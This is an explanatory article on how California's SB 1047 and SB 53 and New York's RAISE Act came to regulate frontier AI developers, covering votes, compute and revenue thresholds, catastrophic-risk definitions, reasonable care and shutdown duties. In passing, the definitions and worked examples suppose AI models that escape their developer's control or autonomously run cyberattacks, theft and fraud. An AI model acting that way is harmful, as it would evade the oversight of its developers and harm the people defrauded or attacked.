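# SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act: how California and New York came to regulate frontier AI developers

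## The three bills and how they became law or failed

Between 2024 and 2026, California and New York tried to regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models with three bills, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on preventing AI disasters, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) was originally close to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and the rewrite brought it close to SB 53. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

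All three bills put duties on the company that trains a model, regardless of how its customers later use it. Most state AI legislation instead regulates particular uses, such as fake sexual images or chatbots that pass for people.

### What the bills regulate

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then be used in many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The report's examples, from March 2025, include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's o3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The most capable models change every few months, so a statute regulating them needs a test that a company can apply to itself in advance.

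Both final laws use training compute as that test. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Legislators set the threshold at 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would reach the threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of theoretical speed.

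SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training on additional data) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good results).

Compute measures how much calculation went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. An efficiently trained model can therefore be at the frontier in the everyday sense and still fall outside the legal definition. Bommasani and colleagues note in compute's favour that a developer can estimate it before training begins and that the data centre's operator may be able to check it. But they think it predicts risk poorly, and they would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter.

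The debate over these bills was also about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Others publish them, as Meta did with Llama 3.3, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back or shut down other people's copies. Rules that require developers to be able to shut models down, or that hold them responsible for what users do with them, therefore worry open-weight developers more than companies that sell access.

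### Why states acted

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI when California's legislature took up SB 1047, or by the time Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had used the same 10^26 threshold, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That summer, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules.

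California also had a practical reason to think its rules would matter, because by the governor's count it is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the bill but accepted the case for state action, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The final version would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a covered model, build in a way to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty harm, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers for violations.

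According to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, including five times after it reached the Assembly. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August. Because both houses of the California legislature must pass the same text, the bill then went back to the Senate, which accepted the Assembly's version by 30 to 9 the next day.

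Press reports give other numbers. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* put the Assembly vote at 41 to 9. The roll call that FastDemocracy reproduces supports the official figure, naming 48 members in favour. The lower count is probably an early tally, because 41 is the bare majority in an 80-seat house and California's Assembly lets members add their votes after the result is known. The Senate figure of 32 to 1, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) also gives, is accurate, but that vote was on the May text. Nine senators voted against the text that went to the governor.

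Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, chiefly because it singled out models by their size and cost without considering where they were used. He wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted", but a California governor cannot strike out parts of a bill of this kind, so he rejected the bill's safety protocols too.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. Legislators also had only 60 calendar days to consider the veto, excluding days of joint recess, under the joint rule printed in the California State Assembly (2024) order of business for 2 October. The bill's history ends on 29 September with consideration of the veto still "pending" and shows no override vote. A frontier AI law in California would now need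 a new bill.

### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced who would advise him on a replacement. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) named three people: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. They were to help the state develop "workable guardrails", starting from a scientific analysis of what frontier models could do, where they were heading and what risks they posed. Although he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding 30 days. One of them, SB 896, required the Governor's Office of Emergency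 Services (Cal OES) to study threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure. Cal OES would later receive incident reports under SB 53.

The three became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In December they published *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), promising the governor and the legislature a draft in early 2025 and a final report by the summer. The co-leads took part as scholars and did not speak for their institutions. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. The draft came out on 18 March 2025 and drew more than 60 outside submissions. The final report followed on 17 June.

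Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify", meaning that policymakers should draw on what the companies know and have independent parties check the companies' claims. Their eight principles favour public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They say they are not arguing for or against any particular bill.

Legislators could still base a bill on the group's report. MultiState, in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), was struck by how closely its principles echoed the vetoed text, especially because Li had lobbied against that bill. The principles resemble SB 1047 only on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports, and none of the eight is a shutdown requirement or a legal duty to prevent harm.

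Wiener had already introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and until the summer it was largely a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. In July, about three weeks after the final report, he added duties to publish safety protocols and report dangerous incidents. On social media, he summed up the difference from SB 1047 as "No liability." Amendments over the following two months narrowed the new text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), describes the result as a "very light-touch" attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations.

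The same analysis lists the bill's supporters and opponents as of September. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, had sponsored the bill, and Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

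LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37 to 0 on 28 May, but this was on the whistleblower version of the bill, six weeks before most of the present law was added, so it does not show unanimous support for a frontier AI law. The Assembly passed the final version by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to it by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, making it the first state law in the country written specifically for frontier AI. The California Governor's Office (2025) included a statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes in its announcement.

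### The RAISE Act and the chapter amendment

New York could have enacted its law before California. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 as matching bills in the two houses. Both houses passed it on 12 June, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Bores predicted that New York would be the first government in the United States to require basic guardrails for AI safety (MLex, *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill*, 2025).

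SB 53 became law before the RAISE Act because New York bills do not go straight to the governor after passing both houses. The legislature holds a bill until someone arranges delivery, and the governor's deadline runs from the day it is delivered. Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) shows that the RAISE Act was delivered only on 9 December, almost six months after it passed. By then SB 53 was law, and Governor Hochul could compare the bill with one that another state had enacted.

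Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, although she wanted changes to its text. New York governors can ask for a chapter amendment, which is a second bill that changes a law soon after it is enacted. The name comes from the chapter number that each new law receives in that year's statutes. The governor and the legislative leaders first agree on the changes, then the governor signs the original bill on the basis of that agreement, and the legislature passes the changes in its next session. The arrangement depends on political trust, because the original text is law until the second bill replaces it.

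The second bill, a chapter amendment, replaced nearly all of the RAISE Act's substance. Legislators introduced it on 6 January 2026, the second of the two houses passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March (law firm Wiley Rein, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment adopted SB 53's main definitions and much of its wording. It also dropped the original ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

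Newsom and Hochul both ended up with disclosure laws, but by different routes. Newsom's only formal power over SB 1047 was to veto it, so California needed a new bill, new hearings and another year. Hochul could negotiate the wording while keeping a veto in reserve, and she signed the rewritten version about three months after the original. Her route is quicker, but it makes the record harder to read, because the text New York's legislators approved in June 2025 differs from the law companies will have to follow in 2027, and both are called the RAISE Act.

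| Text | Sponsor | Passed | Fate | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as enrolled (the final text sent to the governor) | Wiener | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9, August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Take reasonable care against mass-casualty harm, be able to shut models down, hire yearly auditors |
| SB 53 | Wiener | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8, September 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025, in force 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish reports on new models, report critical incidents |
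| RAISE Act as passed | Gounardes and Bores | Both houses, 12 June 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025, then replaced | Keep a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours, release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as amended | Gounardes and Bores's act, on terms negotiated with Hochul | Second house, 11 March 2026 | Signed 27 March 2026, in force 1 January 2027 | Largely SB 53's duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents and a new state office |

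### Four questions about state regulation

Two states have now written rules for an industry that Congress has left alone. Whether that amounts to regulation depends on four questions.

1. Can a state pass binding rules on frontier developers at all? One of the three bills died on a governor's desk, and the other two became law only after their sponsors had given up a good deal.
2. Do the rules require anything that the companies did not already do? Many AI developers had published safety frameworks of their own before either law existed.
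3. When a developer breaks the rules, does the state find out, and does it impose a penalty?
4. Do the rules survive opposition from the federal government, which can try to displace state law through Congress or in the courts?

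## Which developers, models and harms the laws cover

The California and New York laws apply to very few models. In July 2026, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reported that only a handful had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The sponsors meant the laws to cover a small group, but they changed how they selected it. They replaced the test based on a developer's training spending, used in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, with one based on the company's revenue in the final laws.

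### From training cost to company revenue

The enrolled text of SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models", which were those trained using more than 10^26 operations. That computing also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer would estimate the cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations, because a run of 10^26 operations then costs $100 million. If cloud computing became half as expensive, the same run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer apply to it. A developer would then have to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations before it had any duties. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold as cloud computing got cheaper, keeping the bill aimed at companies with a lot of money.

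SB 1047 had a separate threshold for companies that fine-tune an existing model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June 2024 had the same compute threshold but no minimum cost.

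The original developer kept some responsibility for lesser modifications of its model, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". The definition included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This seems to be a drafting error, because legislators can hardly have intended to exclude cheap fine-tuning, which is an easy way to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

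New York started from the same figures. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as passed, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing. Only the final training run counted towards the cost, not experiments or failed attempts. The duties applied to "large developers", who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. Anyone who bought the full intellectual property rights to a model also took on the seller's duties.

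SB 53 dropped the cost test. Under the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model is a frontier developer. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million and also covered some models below the compute threshold. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the enacted SB 53.

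The final laws also cover fewer kinds of model. A frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The laws probably don't cover a very large model trained only on genetic sequences. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed had no such condition, so both could have covered that model.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended |
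|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training cost | Over $100 million | Over $100 million | No test |
| Fine-tuned models | At least 3 × 10^25 further operations, costing over $10 million | No separate threshold | Fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 |
| Distilled models | No separate threshold | Over $5 million in computing | No separate threshold |
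| Company revenue | No test | No test | Over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Any AI model | General-purpose models only |

### Models built from other models

The final laws count the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. It is less clear how the laws apply when two companies carry out different stages.

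Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, and on the most natural reading neither company qualifies. The model would then have no frontier developer, and nobody would have duties under the law for it.

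The RAISE Act as passed also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gives similar answers at a fraction of the cost. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model too if the computing for it cost more than $5 million.

That rule had a narrow effect because only large developers had duties. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have made a frontier model, but it would have had no duties unless its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million. In practice, the rule mainly affected the smaller models that large developers distill from their own larger ones.

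New York dropped the distillation rule when it amended the act, but some summaries still include it. *New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026), a law-firm alert from January, lists the $5 million distillation test alongside the $500 million revenue threshold, although the two figures come from different versions of the act.

Without the rule, a laboratory could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and sell only a smaller model distilled from it with 3 × 10^25 operations. Neither law mentions adding the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total, so the model on sale would probably not be a frontier model. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a frontier model, so this laboratory would then never have to publish one. If its revenue made it a large frontier developer, it would still need a safety framework for the internal model and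 would have to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using it.

### Working out whether a model is over the threshold

A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for a training run from the size of the model and the amount of data:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words that the model trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use just some of their parameters for each token.

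Take a model with 49 billion active parameters, such as Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral. It would reach the threshold after

10^26 / (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 340 trillion. With 34 trillion tokens it would use 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. That is also where the European Union's AI Act draws its line, as Mondaq notes, so a model can be subject to the stricter European rules while remaining far outside the American ones.

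The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok-3, well above it. Both models would stay on the same side of the threshold even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of two, but an error of that size could put a model close to 10^26 on the wrong side.

The formula is least reliable for reinforcement learning, where the model also generates large numbers of trial answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and developers may discard many of the answers without training on them. The statutes count reinforcement learning towards the total but do not specify whether to include discarded answers, abandoned training runs or computing used to produce artificial training data.

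### Who can check the developer's figure

For now, it is mostly developers who determine whether their models are over the compute threshold. Neither final law requires them to publish how much compute they used. The basic transparency report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so an outsider who wants to check has to estimate the model's size and training data.

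SB 1047 would have given the state a second source of evidence: the operators of large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and assess whether they intended to train one. Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such duties.

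New York will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and will publish a list of those that have filed. Under the amended act, the statement must cover ownership, addresses and contacts. The office that runs the scheme can also ask for other information, which could include training compute.

In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The recommendation is not yet law, and this figure would differ from the total computing used to train a model.

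### What a well-funded laboratory with little revenue owes

Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sold almost nothing. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment does not count as revenue. It must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In California it must also follow the whistleblower rules.

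Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a frontier developer that does not qualify as large does not have to write a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, or tell the state about risks from internal use. Both laws also limit their main civil penalties to large frontier developers, which makes the smaller developer's remaining duties hard to enforce. Under SB 1047 or the RAISE Act as passed, the same developer would have had the full set of duties if its training run cost more than $100 million.

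The rule on affiliates closes part of this gap by requiring a laboratory to include the revenue of any company that controls it and of other companies under the same control. The revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control is not counted. Because the threshold applies to the preceding year's revenue, a company whose sales take off in March stays outside the heavier duties until the following January.

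California's legislators knowingly accepted some of this risk. They wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

### New York's territorial limit and exemptions

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The limit was already in the version that passed in June 2025. SB 53 has no equivalent limit, as the policy analyst Justine Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

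The RAISE Act's territorial limit probably makes little difference for models sold to the public. Mondaq interprets both laws, and a similar one that Illinois adopted in July 2026, as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. The limit matters more for models that a company uses only internally. If a Californian laboratory trains and uses a model entirely in California, SB 53 can apply but the RAISE Act does not.

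New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions. The version that passed in 2025 did not require accredited universities to be in New York, but the amendment added that limit. SB 53 has no university exemption. This makes little practical difference for now, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs far more than an ordinary university can afford.

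### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

All of these texts address extreme harm. The earlier texts required developers to take care to prevent events they called critical harm. The final laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of such an event, and use that definition mainly to determine what developers must assess, disclose and report.

| | Critical harm in SB 1047 | Critical harm in the RAISE Act as passed | Catastrophic risk in the final laws |
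|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Causal link | The model causes or materially enables the harm | The developer's use, storage or release of the model causes or materially enables the harm | The developer's activities materially contribute to the harm |
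| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
| Conduct | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous crimes, comparable grave harms | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crimes | Expert-level help with such weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or listed crimes, escape from control |
| Public information excluded | Yes | No | Yes |

Legislators lowered the victim threshold in SB 53 late in the drafting. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 required more than 100 dead or seriously injured people, and legislators later reduced the figure to 50. The final laws therefore cover harms with fewer victims than the RAISE Act did as passed.

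They are also broader on causation, which legislators tried several times to define. An early version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, used the term "hazardous capability". A model had one if it could enable a listed harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Legislators later replaced this comparison with a test of whether a model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

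New York revised its test for when a developer is responsible for harm that another person inflicts. An earlier State Senate print of the bill required the developer's activities to have made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed was much stricter and held the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The amendment replaced that test, and the developer's activities now only have to "materially contribute" to the harm. Legislators could probably accept the looser standard because the definition no longer decides whether a company may release a model.

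The final laws cover a narrower range of conduct than SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, which included autonomous conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The final laws list only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. A deadly industrial explosion caused by a model's reckless conduct might not fit any of these, although the risk could still count if the model had evaded the control of its developer or user. The final laws also omit SB 1047's catch-all category of "other grave harms".

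The final laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from software that includes the model if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate clause, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property, so a $100 billion drop in share prices caused by a model's release would not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk separately, and its definition covers foundation models of any size. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected when reporting a danger from one of the developer's models that falls below the 10^26 threshold.

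### A cyberattack, a wave of fraud and a published recipe

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent breaks into a payment company, steals from its customers and destroys its data, causing $1.2 billion in losses. This is close to what the drafters had in mind, because it is an autonomous cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A developer that can foresee a material risk of such an attack has a catastrophic risk to deal with, even if no attack ever happens.

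The final laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so they exclude an attack that a criminal gang directs at every step. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it is enough that the model helps a person. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. The final laws do not define "meaningful", so a court might have to decide whether they cover an attack in which a gang gives an agent a target and leaves it alone for three days.

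The kind of loss also matters. Stolen money counts, and destroyed data probably does, because both laws include intangible property. A fall in the payment company's share price does not count. Sales lost while its systems are down are harder to classify, because a lost opportunity to earn money is not obviously "damage to, or loss of, property".

Suppose fraudsters use a model to take $2,000 from each of a million people, for a total of $2 billion. Theft by false pretence is on the list of crimes, but thefts by thousands of unconnected fraudsters are not a single incident, and many may be excluded anyway because a human supervised the model. If one unsupervised agent ran the whole campaign, a prosecutor could argue that it was one incident. Neither law defines "incident". SB 1047 expressly included a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, and the RAISE Act as passed had no single-incident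 rule.

The same rule excludes deaths that happen one at a time, so a model that contributed to sixty separate deaths over two years would not meet the definition. Victims could still rely on other law, because both statutes leave existing duties and remedies in place.

Weapons advice is the hardest case. If a model only repeats a recipe from a public website, the risk does not count, because the information is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". But a model might collect fragments from twenty scientific papers, fill in the missing steps and explain why a user's last attempt failed. Even if every fact is public, the finished advice may not be available anywhere in a similar form. In that case the exclusion should not apply, and the help may well be "expert-level".

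Under SB 1047, the test was whether an ordinary person could reasonably obtain the information elsewhere. The final laws don't mention an ordinary person, which makes it easier for a developer to point to an obscure technical source. But they are stricter about other AI models, because the public source must be something other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

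### Compute as a measure of danger

The argument for a compute threshold is mainly practical. A company can work out its duties before training starts, when it cannot yet know what the model will be able to do. A capability threshold would require testing a model that is at least partly trained, and the results would depend on how hard the testers tried. The developer, which would usually do the testing, would have a reason not to try very hard.

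The argument against a fixed compute threshold is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* states that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take half as many by early 2027 and an eighth as many after four years. The threshold would then miss new models that are as powerful as older ones it covers.

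The law firm Orrick notes in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more developers will cross the threshold as they spend more and computing gets cheaper. Mondaq reports projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the best models of their time. The threshold can therefore cover ordinary models while missing capable ones that were trained efficiently. SB 1047's cost test would have excluded some of the ordinary models as prices fell, but it would also have missed more of the efficient ones.

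Another approach is to regulate companies rather than individual models. This suits duties such as security and internal governance, which depend more on how a company operates than on any one model. But California's working group warned that thresholds based on company characteristics, such as the number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players", and said training compute may be the "most attractive option", in passages quoted by the Open Legal Blog Archive. Revenue thresholds have the same weakness, since they would miss the laboratory with $5 billion in investment and no sales.

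The final laws combine all three approaches. Compute determines which developers they cover, and developers with enough revenue have heavier duties. A small company that crossed the compute threshold in 2030 would therefore still avoid those duties. Large frontier developers must also describe, in their safety frameworks, the capability thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk.

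The combination works better for choosing which companies to cover than which models. A leading company has probably trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, which brings the company under the law. But its smaller models can be dangerous without counting as frontier models, and so can an efficient model from a company that has never crossed the threshold. If efficiency keeps improving at close to the rate Reason Foundation gives, these gaps will grow unless legislators change the definitions.

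### Who can change the definitions

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covered, but legislators removed that power before the final vote.

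Under the enacted SB 53, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must advise the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change them. The department has to favour definitions that companies can apply early and easily and that outsiders can verify. The verification requirement may lead it to look again at the missing compute figures.

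The department must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as it fits SB 53's purposes. So far it has little to follow. Mondaq reports that a recent Trump administration order on a voluntary scheme for frontier models set no compute figure and left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. In August, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and showed none filed. Even if a report recommended lowering the threshold, the threshold would not change until the legislature passed a new bill and the governor signed it.

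New York's new office has more authority because it can make rules to carry out the RAISE Act and add reporting requirements. But the 10^26 and $500 million figures are in the statute, and an agency that implements a law normally can't rewrite its definitions. The office must include any changes it recommends to the act in an annual report, starting in January 2028.

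## The duty to prevent harm, and why both governors removed it

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would have made developers responsible for how safe their models were. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let a large developer choose its own precautions but require it to describe and follow them.

### What SB 1047 asked of a developer

The enrolled text of SB 1047 attached duties to two moments, the start of training and the first real use of the model.

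Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers, and had to be able to shut it down. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff had to take responsibility for compliance.

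Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. The developer also had to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

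If a laboratory's tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the laboratory could have trained the model to refuse, filtered requests, restricted access to vetted customers or held the model back. The bill left that choice to the developer and required no state permission. In an open letter of 20 May 2024, Wiener (2024) wrote that he had rejected proposals for a licence and for automatic liability, under which a developer would pay for damage however careful it had been.

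### How a court would judge reasonable care

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* defines it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

American lawyers often explain the standard with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

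B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Courts treat this as a guide and rarely calculate it.

The formula also shows why the standard is hard to apply to frontier AI. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and protects against a $1 billion disaster. If it cuts the chance of the disaster from 4% to 1%, it prevents an average of $30 million in losses (0.03 × $1 billion), and a careful developer would pay for it. If it cuts the chance from 0.4% to 0.1%, it prevents an average of only $3 million, and a careful developer could leave it out. In 2024, nobody could say with confidence which pair of percentages was closer to the truth.

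SB 1047 listed four factors for courts to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers would have given courts a concrete benchmark, but it would also have helped a careless defendant if the whole industry was careless.

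The ban on release was stricter than the duty of care in one respect. It applied whenever there was an unreasonable risk and did not mention the developer's level of care. A developer that tested diligently but misjudged the result could arguably have broken the ban.

### Shutdown, cluster checks and the Board of Frontier Models

A "full shutdown" meant stopping a covered model's training and every copy and derivative the developer controlled. For a company that runs its model on its own servers, this mostly means halting jobs and cutting off access. The developer had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital network that depended on the model.

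The duty would have done little about a stolen copy, which the developer no longer controls. Cluster operators would have provided some protection, because they also had to be able to shut down a customer's computing. But their duties applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, and running a stolen copy takes far less.

Operators also had to record how a customer paid, what it wanted the computing for and which IP addresses it used to manage the work. If the customer came back for another run of that size, they had to check again. These rules would have exposed a developer that tried to train a covered model secretly on rented machines, but not one that ignored the law and used its own data centre, unless the state asked about it.

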